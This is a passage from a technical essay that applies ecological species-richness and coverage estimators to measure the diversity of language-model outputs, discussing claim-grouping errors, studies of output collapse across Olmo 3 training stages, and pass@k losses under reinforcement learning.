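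As with semantic entropy, a small language classifier grouped claims that imply each other. It tested each claim against the six most similar earlier ones. The claim joined the group of its best match, or started a new group if nothing matched.

### Why equal samples understate the difference

Suppose one model makes ten different claims about a topic and another makes 40, and each model makes all its claims equally often. An evaluator collects 40 claims from each. The narrow model's sample will probably contain all ten of its claims, each perhaps two to six times. A typical sample from the broad model contains 26 of its 40 claims, with 15 singletons, eight doubletons and three claims that appear three times. The broad model is four times as diverse, but its sample has only 2.6 times as many different claims because 14 are missing.

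Taking more claims from both would reduce the problem, but the evaluator doesn't know in advance how many are enough. Coverage shows how complete each sample is. Wright and colleagues estimate it with a formula from Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*:

C = 1 − (f1/n) · [(n − 1)·f1 / ((n − 1)·f1 + 2·f2)]

Without the bracket, this is the Good–Turing estimate. The bracket corrects for the fact that f1/n strictly applies to a sample of n − 1. A kind unseen after n − 1 draws stays unseen after the nth with a chance of one minus the kind's probability. Chiu and Chao estimate the average probability of a singleton kind as 2·f2/((n − 1)·f1 + 2·f2), and the bracket is one minus this estimate. For the broad model, the estimated probability is 2.7%, close to the true 2.5%. The formula gives a coverage of 63.5%, compared with a true 65%. In samples of thousands of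 claims, the bracket is usually so close to one that it has little effect.

The narrow model's sample has no singletons, so its estimated coverage is 100%. To lower that to the broad model's level, the evaluator randomly keeps ten of the sample's 40 claims. Sets of ten drawn this way have an estimated coverage of 63% on average.

| Measure | Narrow model | Broad model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of claims | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
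| Different claims, 40 from each model | 10 | 26 | 2.6 |
| Effective number of order 1, 40 from each model | 9.4 | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| Different claims, equal coverage | 6.7 | 26 | 3.9 |
| Effective number of order 1, equal coverage | 6.1 | 23.7 | 3.9 |

When claims are equally common, a sample that covers 65% of the probability also contains 65% of the claims. Comparing models at equal coverage therefore nearly recovers the true ratio, though not the true totals. The broad model's 23.7 is for a sample that covers only 65% of its output probability, so such figures are useful mainly for comparison.

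The choice between equal sample size and equal coverage matters in real surveys too. Chao and Jost reanalyzed beetle catches from two tropical sites. The regrown forest yielded 140 species among 976 beetles, and the old-growth forest yielded 112 species among 237. Reducing the larger catch to 237 beetles leaves about 70 species, which makes the old-growth forest 1.6 times as rich. But a catch of 237 beetles covers 85% of the regrown forest's population and only 65% of the old-growth forest's. When the regrown forest's catch is reduced to 65% coverage as well, it has 31 species, which makes the old-growth forest 3.6 times as rich.

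The ratio also depends on the coverage chosen. It is about 1.0 at 20% coverage, 2.2 at 50% and, with some extrapolation, 4.7 at 80%. The ratio is smaller at low coverage because only the most common species count there, and the forests differ mainly in their rare ones. Wright and colleagues use the lowest coverage that any model reached on a topic, so one very incomplete sample can hide differences among all the others. Chao and Jost recommend sampling each community until it reaches a target coverage, which also avoids discarding data. This would be easy with language models, since more responses are always available.

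### More diverse over time, but less than a web search

Diversity rose from one release to the next in most model sizes of every family except Qwen. The largest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, and GPT-5's effective number of claims was more than five times GPT-4o's. GPT-5 averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, the most of any model. The top 40 Google results for each topic had 3,110, or 18.7% more.

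Wright and colleagues regard that gap as a minimum because they left the search sample as it was on topics where it had lower coverage than every model, which understates the diversity of the search results. But the coverage formula fits search results less well than it fits a model's responses, because a search engine's top 40 results are a ranked selection of pages by many authors, not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

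Retrieval raised the average from about 940 effective claims to about 1,600. Some of this gain comes from the set-up, because Wright and colleagues shuffled the more relevant passages to vary what each prompt contained. A product that always retrieves the same few passages might gain less. Retrieval also helped more for countries with more diverse search results, with a correlation of 0.73. The searches ran from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most.

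Small models were more diverse than large ones. In a regression that controlled for retrieval and model version, medium-sized models had about 910 effective claims, models with up to 8 billion parameters had 219 more, and models with at least 27 billion had 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and therefore repeat the same material. Mistakes could also explain part of the difference, because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones. A small model that gives a different wrong date in every essay scores higher than a large one that always gives the right date. Checking the accuracy of a sample of the rare claims would help separate these explanations.

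The same caution applies to the rise over time, although newer models probably make fewer mistakes. Longer responses might contribute instead. Equal coverage corrects for the number of claims collected, but longer responses may include details that a short overview would omit. The study also cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning because it included no base models.

Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia. For five of eight countries, the claims that matched English Wikipedia were significantly more diverse than those that matched the local-language version. The reverse was true for none of the eight. The prompts were in English, so these results describe what English-speaking users would read.

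### The Artificial Hivemind study

Another study from October 2025, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the rising trend. The study collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real user queries. It converted the responses to vectors with an embedding model and averaged the similarity of all pairs. For 25 leading models, the average was above 0.8 in 79% of model-request combinations. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When all 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, their 1,250 responses formed two visible clusters on a two-dimensional map, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

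Average similarity is like a collision probability in which near matches count as partial matches. Its inverse is therefore an effective number of order 2, the type Leinster and Cobbold proposed for kinds that resemble one another. An average of 0.8 corresponds to 1.25 effective responses. Random pairs from the whole pool, mostly responses to different requests, had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, which corresponds to only five to ten effective responses. The scale is narrow, so a large change in the content of the responses may barely change the effective number.

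Wright and colleagues note, for example, that "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation have a similarity of 0.94 in the embedding model they used. They also applied the Hivemind measure to their own responses, with that embedding model in place of OpenAI's. Most models then looked about equally repetitive, with little change over time and no visible effect of size or retrieval. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the average similarity fell by 0.2, while the effective number of claims rose more than fivefold. The choice of measure alone can therefore produce much of the disagreement.

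The prompts differed as well. Jiang and colleagues repeated the same request 50 times, which shows how much a model's output varies when the prompt stays the same. Wright and colleagues used 200 different templates once each, so their figures include variety caused by the prompts. Wright and colleagues also left out creative-writing templates, but more than half of the queries in Jiang and colleagues' full collection ask for creative content. A model could easily give many different facts about democracy but only two metaphors for time.

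The claim counts also don't measure how similar the models are to each other. Two models with 2,000 effective claims each might make the same claims or entirely different ones. Pooling their samples equally would distinguish these cases, because the pooled effective number would be 2,000 if the models made the same claims at the same rates and 4,000 if they shared none.

Small changes to a prompt can affect similarity too. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, collected sets of 150 stories, slogans or unusual uses for objects from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for a response that would stand out from others to the same task lowered average similarity by 0.04 to 0.06, and automatic quality scores rose. They also rarefied the sets by size, which doesn't change pairwise similarity on average because a random subset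 has the same expected average as the full set.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) instead compares models' answers with an outside list. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of the physicists on a Wikipedia list. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, they gave only Euclid's proof, although at least 200 proofs exist. The paper calls the share of valid answers that appear "epistemic coverage", which differs from Good–Turing coverage. Ten copies of Euclid's proof have an estimated Good–Turing coverage of 100%, because the sample has no singletons, but they include less than 1% of the known proofs.

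### When the grouping is wrong

All these claim counts depend on how the classifier grouped the claims. Wright and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of the groups, and it rated their cohesion at 4.17 out of 5. It also judged that 13.79% of the unclustered claims it tested belonged in a group. These claims are false singletons, and the number of singletons largely determines the estimates of coverage and richness.

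The earlier sample of 100 answers shows how strong the effect is. It has 20 kinds, including eight singletons and four doubletons, and 30 of the answers belong to the most common kind. Suppose the classifier takes five of those 30 that are worded unusually and puts each in its own group. Or suppose it makes the opposite mistake and merges five real singletons into the most common kind.

| Measure | Correct grouping | Five answers split off | Five singletons merged |
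|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Singletons | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| Estimated coverage | 92% | 87% | 97% |
| Chao1 estimate of richness | 27.9 | 45.9 | 16.1 |
| Order 1, from sample proportions | 10.1 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Order 2 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 5.7 |

Five misplaced answers out of 100 raise the richness estimate by 64% or lower it by 42%. The estimates at orders 1 and 2 change much less, by about a fifth to a quarter.

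Reducing samples to equal coverage can make this worse. Suppose two models have identical distributions, but one varies its wording more, so only its sample contains the five false singletons. At 100 answers each, the model with more varied wording appears 24% more diverse at order 1. Its estimated coverage is also lower, so the evaluator cuts the other sample to match, leaving about 57 answers with an effective number of 9.2. The false difference grows to 37%. Wright and colleagues' ranking of models is therefore most reliable if the classifier makes mistakes at a similar rate for all of them.

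A larger sample doesn't help. The model eventually repeats its rare answers, so real singletons become rarer, but false ones keep accumulating. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language-model judges grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. Their most common error was splitting wordy refusals. If every error created a false singleton, the estimated missing mass would never fall much below 6%, even for a model with only two possible answers.

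Other material, such as computer programs, can be much harder to group. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tested implication-based grouping, the approach that Wright and colleagues use, on programs. For more than 80% of the Python and SQL prompts, the classifier put every program in a single group. Grouping programs by what they do gave a much wider range of group counts. An evaluator using the implication test would have found no singletons for most prompts and concluded that the samples were complete.

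### How microbial ecologists handle false singletons

Microbial ecologists have faced this problem since they began identifying bacteria from large numbers of short DNA sequences. An error in reading a sequence can make a common species look like a new one that appears once. Huse, Mark Welch and colleagues (2010), in *Ironing out the wrinkles in the rare biosphere through improved OTU clustering*, measured the effect with a culture of *E. coli* that should have given two groups. The standard method produced 1,042 groups from 215,618 sequences.

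Reading errors were only part of the cause. Even when Huse and colleagues kept only sequences with at most two errors, the standard method found 129 groups instead of the correct two. It required a new sequence to be close to every member of a group, so two slightly wrong copies of the same sequence could end up in different groups. Comparing sequences in pairs and using their average distance gave the correct two groups. For the full data, they added a step in which the most common sequences first absorb their near neighbors, which cut the number of groups from 1,042 to 88. The number of remaining false groups increased with sample size, by one or two per 1,000 sequences.

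An evaluator could run a similar test by writing many paraphrases of a few known answers and counting how many groups the classifier finds. The count also depends on the rule for adding a claim to a group. Wright and colleagues added a claim if it matched any one member, which limits splitting but can chain together claims that differ. They therefore ran a second algorithm to break up groups of more than 100 claims.

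Some programs for processing DNA delete all singletons. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024) point out in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used with such data* that this makes Chao1 and ACE meaningless. Without singletons, Chao1 adds nothing to the number of kinds seen, and estimated coverage is always 100%. Kleine Bardenhorst, Vital and colleagues (2022) found in *Richness estimation in microbiome data obtained from denoising pipelines* that rarefaction curves also level off early in data processed this way, which makes the sampling look sufficient when it isn't.

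Results improved when the program pooled information across samples and kept a sequence that appeared once in one sample if it also appeared in another. In one set of stool samples, this raised the average number of singletons from one to 251 and the average number of kinds from 256 to 820. Evaluators could similarly trust a claim that one model makes once more if another model also makes it. But this would not help confirm a real behavior that only one model has, which may be the behavior a safety evaluator most wants to find.

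Chiu and Chao discard the observed singletons and estimate their number from the kinds seen two, three and four times, which errors affect less. By the same reasoning as for Chao1, moved up by one count, doubletons and tripletons give a lower bound on the singletons. Adding a correction for the bias of that bound gives

estimated f1 = 4·f2²/(3·f3) − f2·f3/(2·f4)

A sample of viral DNA from pig feces contained 8,025 singletons among 9,988 sequences, but the formula gave only 2,831. Replacing the observed number with this estimate raised coverage from about 20% to 41% and cut the Chao1 estimate from 62,057 kinds to 10,261. The order-2 estimate also fell, from 27,801 to 6,404, so a higher order gives limited protection against surplus singletons when they make up most of the sample. Ecologists have since used the correction in practice. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding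 data* describes a survey of insect diversity in which researchers removed the estimated surplus of singletons at random before standardizing the samples by coverage.

For the 100 answers, the formula estimates 6.7 singletons whether or not the five answers are split off, because splitting them off doesn't change the other low counts. The estimate is close to the true eight partly by luck. It would be 19 if one fewer kind had appeared three times, and 1 if one more had. The method needs large samples, such as the thousands of claims per topic that Wright and colleagues collected. It also assumes that grouping errors mostly produce singletons, but a language model may repeat an unusual wording several times, which would create false doubletons and tripletons that the formula doesn't correct for.

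### How fine a kind should be

Some apparent grouping errors come from different standards for how similar two outputs must be to count as the same kind. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989" are different kinds under Wright and colleagues' rule, because the first does not imply the second. But they told their judge to accept a claim into a group if it contained the group's shared information plus extra detail. Some of the 13.79% may therefore be claims that the classifier separated correctly under its stricter rule.

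Wright and colleagues also tried grouping claims by similarity alone, with settings that gave a comparable number of groups. The share of unclustered claims that belonged in a group fell to 0.4%, but cohesion fell from 4.17 to 3.48, which means the looser grouping merged more claims that did not belong together. They compared the quality of the groups but not the resulting model rankings, so it is uncertain how much the rankings depend on the grouping method.

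Ecologists similarly decide how much two DNA sequences can differ and still count as the same kind. Deng and colleagues suggest returning to groups of sequences that are at least 97% alike for estimating richness, because errors in reading the DNA matter less at that level. The equivalent for language models would be to group claims by the fact or event they concern and ignore differences in detail.

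How finely to divide outputs into kinds depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The 1,250 metaphors about time form roughly two kinds by theme but many more by wording. A safety evaluator could treat all instructions for making a weapon as one kind. A few examples are then enough to count the behavior as seen, and further methods add nothing to the missing mass. If the evaluator instead treats each method as a separate kind, each new method is a singleton when it first appears, and the same transcripts give a lower estimate of coverage.

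## Olmo 3 before and after preference tuning

The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage of training its Olmo 3 family of open models. Researchers can use them to compare a base model with its own preference-tuned version, which none of the diversity studies so far did. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used 13 of these checkpoints to find the stage at which answers become less varied.

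### Three routes from one base model

All 13 checkpoints have 7 billion parameters and share one base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They were first trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO on about 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. The Instruct models answer directly and went through the same three stages with more varied data, including answers from several GPT models. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

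Karouzos and colleagues gave every model the same 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, computer programs, short stories and questions on contested topics. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and deleted the Think models' reasoning so that only final answers counted. Their main measure is the average distance between the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt. Like a collision probability, it averages over pairs, so rare answers barely affect it. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

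| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Karouzos and colleagues also calculated the Vendi Score, an effective number of order 1 that accounts for similarity between answers. It fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models, out of a possible 16. For short stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the final Think model scored 1.3, so its 16 answers were nearly one answer in different words.

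The models did vary their words. For the Think model's stories, a length-adjusted count of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise may have come from less repetition within each story, which also raises the count. An evaluator who grouped answers by exact wording could easily have concluded that training had increased diversity.

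The Instruct row needs careful reading because Instruct training did not start from the base model. Its SFT stage started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity, and reduced the loss to 38%, probably because its examples came from more sources. Further training can therefore restore much of a model's lost diversity, although the recovered answers need not be the ones it lost.

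Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and concluded that this recovers no diversity. But in their data, the average distance rose on all three summarization tasks, from 0.16 to 0.32, from 0.09 to 0.22 and from 0.09 to 0.17. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety may consist of poor summaries. The change was small on most other tasks.

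### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Losing some of this variety was an improvement, because it came from wrong answers. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt and the final Think model solved 93%, and wrong answers tend to differ from one another more than right ones. Karouzos and colleagues therefore recalculated diversity using only correct answers, for prompts with at least two of them. On GSM8K, the average distance between answers fell from 0.172 to 0.051 when all answers were included, and from 0.135 to 0.050 when only correct ones were. The fall among correct answers was about 70% as large as the fall among all answers.

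The share of the fall that Karouzos and colleagues attribute to narrowing among correct answers varies by task. It is about 83% on instructions with a checkable format, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on the programming benchmark MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. These shares are uncertain. For the final Think model on MBPP, the published average distances imply about 65%.

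The HumanEval figure also has a selection problem. With 16 attempts, the base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%). Its average for correct answers therefore covers a small set of problems, probably easy ones with little room for variety, while the final models' averages cover nearly all 164. Comparing only problems that both models solved at least twice would remove this bias.

The narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful. Choosing the most frequent of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised the final Think model's by only 0.4 points. The Think model was still much more accurate than the base model. Stories and contested questions have no single correct answer, so this analysis can't separate harmful narrowing from better quality. A language-model judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time, even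 though the tuned models' stories were much more alike.

### How far preference tuning is to blame

In the Think models, preference tuning caused little of the drop. SFT, which trains the model to copy examples and uses no preferences, removed 62 points, and DPO then removed four more. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the SFT examples varied too little because they came from two teachers.

The Instruct models give better evidence that preference tuning reduces diversity. DPO removed 23 of the 62 points they still had, more than a third. The effect varied widely by task, from a loss of 63 points on predicting program output to a gain of 21 points on GSM8K, which reinforcement learning then more than reversed. DPO may have done less to the Think models because they had less diversity left to lose. But the two routes also used different preference data, and neither applied DPO directly to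 the base model, so the study can't show what DPO would do by itself.

The RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning can leave diversity nearly intact, but they also improved much less. Their accuracy on GSM8K was 50–61%, around the base model's 56%, and a method that changes a model's answers very little will also preserve their variety.

Sampling at temperature 0.6 lowered the base model's diversity by about 11% from its level at the recommended settings, so the comparison with the tuned models slightly understates how much diversity training removed. Karouzos and colleagues did not test the tuned models at a higher temperature, which might have restored some variety.

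The effects of SFT and DPO were closer in size in an experiment on OLMo 2, the previous generation. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to draw at random from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and repeated each request 200 times. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. The error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. It also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, so preference tuning isn't necessary for this kind of collapse.

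*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) also finds that diversity falls steadily during the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but in that model the measures of wording and meaning agree. Their disagreement in Olmo 3 may therefore depend on the model or the tasks. These studies support the claim that preference tuning can reduce diversity, but not that it is the main cause of the reduction in every model.

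### How small preferences become large differences

RLHF and DPO usually aim at the same theoretical target. The tuned model should earn a high average reward without moving too far from a reference model, typically the one that SFT produced. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the tuned model to the reference. The distribution that maximizes it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

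where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β·log Z minus β times the KL divergence from the tuned model to π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

A small β makes the formula very sensitive to rewards, so a mild preference among raters is enough for a severe collapse. If raters prefer answer A to answer B two times in three, the difference in reward under the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences is the logarithm of the odds, here log 2. With β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, A's probability relative to B's rises by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. If the reference model had 100 equally likely answers and raters preferred one of them to each of the others by the same margin, that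 answer would end up with 91% of the probability.

Collapse can also occur when the answers are equally good. Typicality bias is a suspected tendency of raters to prefer familiar text, which is also the text that the reference model finds most probable. One way to represent it is to add α·log π_ref(y) to the true reward. The target then becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

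Suppose α is 0.5 and one of two equally good answers is twice as probable as the other. Raters then choose the more probable one 59% of the time. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, so tuning turns the ratio of 2 to 1 into 64 to 1. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one sixth, with temperature applied to whole answers instead of tokens.

Olmo 3 is a poor test of typicality bias, because models rather than people supplied much of its preference data. Its final reinforcement learning stage also had no KL penalty, so the formula doesn't describe that stage. Even for DPO, the formula gives the ideal end point, which a finite training run may not reach.

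The formula also allows diversity to increase. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has a 90% chance of giving a wrong answer and 10% of giving the right one. A reward that multiplies the odds of the right answer by nine makes both equally likely, which raises the Hill number of order 2 from 1.2 to 2.

A finite reward can make an answer extremely rare but cannot remove it, because the formula multiplies each probability by a positive number. Richness therefore stays the same after tuning, unless a decoding rule such as top-p removes some answers.

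### One hundred answers before and after

An invented example illustrates the effect on the estimators. A base model has 100 possible answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 1%. After tuning, one answer has a probability of 90% and the other 99 share the remaining 10% equally. An evaluator draws 100 answers from each model. The table gives exact averages over all such samples, except in the last row.

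| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| True richness | 100 | 100 |
| Kinds seen in 100 draws | 63.4 | 10.5 |
| Singletons | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| Doubletons | 18.5 | 0.45 |
| Coverage | 63% | 91% |
| True Hill number of order 1 | 100 | 2.2 |
| True Hill number of order 2 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Chao1 estimate | about 100, standard error about 16 | usually between 16 and 105 |

After preference tuning, the number of kinds seen falls by a factor of six and the Hill number of order 2 by a factor of about 80, while coverage rises from 63% to 91%. In terms of occurrences, the sample represents the tuned model better, because only 9% of that model's future answers will be of an unseen kind, compared with 37% for the base model. But an evaluator who relied on coverage alone would miss that the sample contains only about 11% of the tuned model's possible kinds of answer, compared with 63% of the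 base model's.

Coverage rises under collapse because it depends on both the sample and the model. The tuned model's most common answer alone contributes 90 percentage points, and almost any sample will include it. Coverage therefore can't measure collapse, but it is still useful for making samples comparable. If the evaluator draws 239 answers from the base model, its coverage also reaches 91%. At that level, the base model's sample contains 91 kinds of answer and the tuned model's contains 10 or 11.

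Chao1 works well for the base model because all its answers are equally common, the case in which the lower bound is exact. The expected counts give 63.4 + 0.99 × 37.0²/(2 × 18.5) = 100. The tuned model also has 100 answers, but its sample contains too few repeats of rare ones. About 63% of samples have no doubletons, in which case the estimate depends only on the number of singletons. It is 22 with six singletons, 56 with ten, and 105 with fourteen. The median estimate is about 45.

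An evaluator who compared Chao1 estimates would therefore often conclude that tuning had removed half of the answers when it had removed none. Because tuning made the rare answers ten times rarer, the evaluator needs 1,000 draws from the tuned model for them to appear about as often as the base model's answers did in 100 draws. The expected counts then again give an estimate of 100 answers.

We could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that tuning had removed no answers when it had. Suppose tuning had removed 50 answers and divided the 10% among the remaining 49 rare ones. A sample of 100 would then contain 10.1 kinds on average instead of 10.5, and coverage would be almost the same. No estimator could reliably detect such a small difference in one sample of that size.

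### Lost answers or rarer ones

The best evidence on whether training removes answers comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training only made correct answers more common, pass@k should rise for every k. But often the trained model scores higher with one attempt and the starting model scores higher with hundreds or thousands.

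Wu and colleagues compared models question by question, usually with 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per question. The starting models had already learned to reason from examples, so the comparison tests the reinforcement learning stage, not all the training since the base model. The table shows how many questions each model solved at least once.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Solved only after | Solved only before |
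|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, because a question that a model solves only once in 5,000 attempts could just as well have gone unsolved. But chance would produce roughly as many gains as losses, and the first four rows have too many losses relative to gains for chance to explain. Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses could easily be due to chance.

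The losses are small compared with the gains in reliability. An earlier version of ProRL solved 96% of hard graph-coloring problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both reached 100% by 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the starting model scored 40%.

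The trained model may be able to solve a question even if it failed in every sample. Zero successes in 8,192 attempts show with 95% confidence only that the chance of success is below about one in 2,700. Wu and colleagues also measured the models' perplexity on correct reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity rises as text becomes less probable. On competition problems from 2024 that only the starting model had solved, the average perplexity per token rose from 1.70 before training to 2.12 after. Over 100 tokens, this difference makes a particular wording about four billion times less likely. That wording still has a probability above zero, but nobody would find it by sampling. The model may still produce the same solution in other words.

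So reinforcement learning has made some solutions too rare to find, but the evidence does not show that it has made any impossible. This distinction matters little to a user with ten attempts but more to a safety evaluator, because a different prompt, a higher temperature or further training could make a rare behavior common again.

### Why correct answers become rarer

If training treats each question separately, the reweighting formula cannot explain these losses, so they must come from something it leaves out. Wu and colleagues prove that when correct answers earn a reward of one and wrong answers earn zero, ideal reweighting multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor, which is at least one. Pass@k therefore can't fall for any k.

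One explanation is that a model uses the same methods on many questions. Suppose method A solves 90 of 100 problems and method B solves only the other ten, and the model starts by using each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%, and with 16 attempts it solves nearly all the problems. Training rewards A more often, so the model comes to use A 99% of the time. Pass@1 rises to 89%, but pass@16 falls to 91%, because the model now uses B in only one attempt in a hundred. With 1,000 attempts, it again solves almost all 100 problems.

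Liu (2026) develops this idea mathematically in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proving that when each method is the only way to solve some problems, any shift that raises pass@1 must make at least one problem harder. No problem has to become harder if one method is at least as good as the others on every problem. It is uncertain how specialized a real model's methods are, so the theorem doesn't show that reinforcement learning always sacrifices rare solutions.

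*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the effect spreads between questions. It tracked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B during reinforcement learning. On questions the trained models had not solved, they gave fewer distinct answers than the starting models. The models never earned a reward for a correct answer on those questions, so the narrowing probably spread from questions they had learned to solve.

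The training method also affects how many problems a model can solve over repeated attempts. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of mathematics problems, using either SFT or a reinforcement learning method called DAPO. On the Minerva benchmark, with one attempt per problem, the DAPO model solved 41% and the SFT model 36%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 67%, the starting model 63% and the DAPO model 55%. SFT caused the largest drop in diversity in the Olmo results, but a model can solve more problems even as its answers become much more alike. The Think model's SFT stage cut the diversity of answers to geometry problems by 46% while raising the share solved in 16 attempts from 50% to 60%.

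These experiments checked answers for correctness, not preference, so their results apply only partly to preference tuning. A preference reward can favor one acceptable answer over another, in which case even ideal reweighting will make some acceptable answers rarer, without any interference between questions.

### Asking for several answers at once

As CogGym's results suggested, a tuned model may keep information about alternatives that it almost never chooses. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate 100 survey respondents for each of 100 questions about public opinion. The total variation distance between the simulated and real answers averaged 0.46. When they instead asked the model once for the percentage of people who would choose each option, the distance was 0.22. They note that this is essentially verbalized sampling, a method Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that asks a model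 for possible answers and their probabilities.

In another test, GPT-4o's error fell from 0.52 to 0.03 when it described a distribution instead of drawing from it. But the prompt had already stated the distribution, so the model only had to repeat it. The survey result is better evidence because the model had to supply the percentages itself.

Verbalized sampling could therefore help an evaluator find answers that ordinary sampling would take thousands of draws to reach. But a list of answers shows what the model can name when asked for variety, and its stated probabilities may not match how often the model would give each answer to a user. An evaluator who applies a species estimator to these lists should treat each list as one sampling unit, as with KnowSum's lists of theorems.

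### What a sound comparison would report

No published study appears to have applied Good–Turing coverage, Chao1 or a related species estimator to a base model and its own preference-tuned version. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) comes close by applying ecologists' Shannon and Simpson indices to the grammar and vocabulary of generated news. News from newer, instruction-tuned models was less diverse than news from older base models. But the two groups also differed in training data, size and prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

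The Olmo checkpoints would support a much better test. Sixteen answers are too few to estimate coverage for one prompt, since the root-mean-square error could be nearly 20 percentage points, but averaging the estimates over 500 prompts reduces the error to about one point. A researcher could group the answers that Karouzos and colleagues sampled and estimate average coverage reliably for every stage of training. The same groups would also give collision probabilities, which measure collapse itself.

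For a new comparison, an evaluator should sample every checkpoint with the same prompts and no truncation, then pool the answers from all checkpoints before sorting them into kinds, so that each kind means the same thing before and after tuning. The report should include Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2 with their uncertainty, and the number of kinds at equal sample size and at equal coverage. It should present coverage as a description of each sample. It should give Chao1 only as a lower bound, with the number of doubletons used to calculate it.

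Reporting several orders shows when diversity profiles cross, meaning that one model is more diverse at some orders and less diverse at others. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) reports such a crossing after GPT-2 was repeatedly trained on its own output. After nine rounds, samples of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer different words, but the Hill number of order 2 was 1.9 times as high because the most common words had become less dominant. The experiment did not test preference tuning. Srivastava recommends publishing the whole profile with a separate measure of quality, because fine-tuning on human text produced a similar split while the model's predictions improved. For tasks with correct answers, the evaluator should also report diversity among correct answers, on prompts that both models can solve.

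None of these figures shows what happened to a particular answer. To find out, the evaluator has to look for the base model's kinds of answer in the tuned model's sample. If a kind made up 1% of the base model's answers and never appears in 3,000 from the tuned model, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its probability is now below 0.1%. That would make it at least ten times rarer, but it doesn't prove that tuning removed it.

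With open weights, the evaluator can also calculate how probable the base model's answers are under the tuned model. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define a suitable measure as the share of one model's answers that another model makes at least N times less likely. They call this measure coverage, but it is different from Good–Turing coverage. In the example of 100 answers, 99% of the base model's answers become at least nine times less likely after tuning, and none becomes ten times less likely. The measure detects the collapse that Good–Turing coverage misses, and shows that the tuned model can still produce all the answers. For longer answers, it compares exact wordings, so if a model expressed the same ideas in a new style, those ideas would also appear to have become rare.

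## Software tests and agent logs: estimating what testing has missed

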